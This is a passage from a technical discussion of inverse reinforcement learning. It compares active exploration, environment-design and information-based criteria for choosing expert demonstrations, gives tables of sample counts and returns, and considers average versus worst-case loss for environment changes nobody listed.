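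AceIRL computes a limit on the reward error for each state and action from the number of visits there, then adds up these limits along possible routes to bound the loss from the starting state. A greedy version explores wherever this bound is largest. The full version chooses the exploration that should reduce the bound most, counting only policies that could still be optimal. The table shows how many samples each method needed to bring the regret below 0.4, on a scale where 0 is the best policy and 1 the worst.

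| Environment | TRAVEL, samples anywhere | Random exploration | AceIRL, greedy | AceIRL, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Paths | 1,560 | 17,840 | 24,180 | 10,780 |
| Double Chain | 1,120 | 23,640 | 16,240 | 11,580 |
| Small grid | 35 | 45 | 46 | 48 |

The full version needed 40% fewer samples than random exploration on Four Paths, but the greedy version needed more than random. This shows that exploring the most uncertain places isn't the same as reducing the uncertainty that matters. On the small grid, targeted exploration made no difference. A regret of 0.4 is also a lenient target, and the experiments don't test a learned reward after the environment changes.

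### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

If the learner can change the environment, it can block path A itself and watch what the expert does. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the environment $T$ in which even the best available policy has the highest expected regret:

$$\max_{T}\,\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\mid D}\big[V^*_{R,T} - V^{\pi}_{R,T}\big]$$

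At the junction, this score is 0 with every path open and 2.5 with A blocked. With both A and B blocked, it is 0 again, because the robot has no choice to make. The learner therefore asks for a demonstration with only A blocked. If the maximum score falls to zero, the optimal policy for the posterior's mean reward is provably optimal in every environment on the list.

One experiment used a maze with three goals and strips of lava, where the learner could move obstacles and saw two demonstrations in each maze. After three mazes, it had located all three goals. In a fixed maze, the expert always walked to the nearest goal, so the learner never found the others. The learner also failed to locate all three goals after three random mazes.

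Larger tests on simulated robots used a handful of separately estimated rewards instead of the posterior. Each method used 50 demonstrations. The table shows average returns in ten new environments, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

| Method | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
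| One environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Copying the expert's actions | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

Learning from several environments helped on all three robots, but choosing which environments to use helped only in the maze and on Swimmer. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, most of the benefit came from the variety of environments. On Swimmer, a policy that copied the expert's actions in one environment transferred better than any learned reward, probably because the same movements work well under all the variations.

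Villin and colleagues compared this regret criterion with their own, which measures information about the reward. They trained on ten sets of dynamics, some more alike than others, then tested on 1,000 new ones. After 100 demonstrations, the worst loss was 0.13 for the information criterion, 0.17 for the regret criterion, 0.20 for using the ten sets in turn and 0.24 for using only one. When the ten sets all differed by about the same amount, the first three methods were nearly tied, at around 0.03. These losses include their bonus for randomness, which favours a learner that knows the exact reward.

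The two criteria also rank mazes differently when the expert can't reach any goal. Kleine Buening and colleagues regard these mazes as useless, and their criterion avoids them because no policy can lose much there. But Villin and colleagues' learner often chose them. In an open maze with unreachable goals, their expert wanders at random, which shows that all the reachable squares have the same reward. With Villin and colleagues' criterion, the learner needed only 20 demonstrations to match what it achieved with 100 when it took the mazes in turn.

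### Averaging the loss over environments

Defenders of the value-loss measure can reply that the junction example uses the wrong environment, not the wrong measure. If the robot will face blocked paths, the loss should include them:

$$\bar L = \sum_T \mu(T)\;\mathbb{E}_{R\mid D}\big[V^*_{R,T} - V^{\pi_T}_{R,T}\big]$$

Here μ(T) is how often environment $T$ is expected to occur at deployment, and $\pi_T$ is the policy the apprentice would use there. If A is blocked one day in 20, the average loss is 0.05 × 2.5 = 0.125, so a learner with a tolerance of 0.1 keeps asking. One demonstration with A blocked lowers the expected loss on such a day from 2.5 to 0.03.

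This is a good reply. Lazzati and Metelli, like Ellis and colleagues, already judge a reward by how it works in the environment where it will be used. But the average loss can be small even when a rare loss is large. If A is blocked one day in 100, the average loss is only 0.025, so the learner stops, although it still has an even chance of losing 5 on that day. A user who can't accept that risk should limit the loss in the worst environment, as Kleine Buening and colleagues do.

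The reply requires much more computation. MCMC provides optimal Q-values for the training environment as it samples rewards, but not for any other environment. With 500 reward samples and 100 environments, checking the average loss once requires solving 50,000 planning problems. For the robot version of environment design, the number of policies to train grows with the number of environments times the square of the number of rounds. Villin and colleagues avoid most of this computation by reusing policies that the learner has already computed to estimate the reward.

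The designer must also know in advance which environments will occur, how often, and the dynamics of each, or at least have a simulator for each. The apprentice must recognise which environment it is in so that it can plan again. Measuring a loss also doesn't provide a way to reduce it. A learner with the flood on its list would know that it might lose 8.3 from the dock, but no number of demonstrations on dry roads would lower this figure.

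### Changes that nobody listed

If the list of environments is complete, measuring the spread of reward parameters adds little for a learner that only has to act. A learner guided by average loss would also ask to see the expert with A blocked, and could then ignore differences too small or too rare to matter.

The two views still differ on changes that nobody listed. If the designer forgets that A could be blocked, μ is zero for that environment and the learner stops at once. A learner using Reward-EIG carries on, and after about 150 demonstrations it will probably have seen the expert take B or C and learned which is better. This protection takes many demonstrations, but it doesn't require anyone to have foreseen the fallen tree. Lazzati and Metelli likewise suggest using the distance between rewards as the loss when the application isn't yet known.

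But this protection extends only to what the expert's behaviour can reveal. Villin and colleagues prove an upper limit with two parts on the loss in an unlisted environment. One part shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other comes from directions of the reward that none of the training environments reveal, and stays the same however many demonstrations the learner collects. So for a change like the flood, having demonstrations from a road where crossing can fail matters more than whether the learner measures its uncertainty about the reward or the policy.
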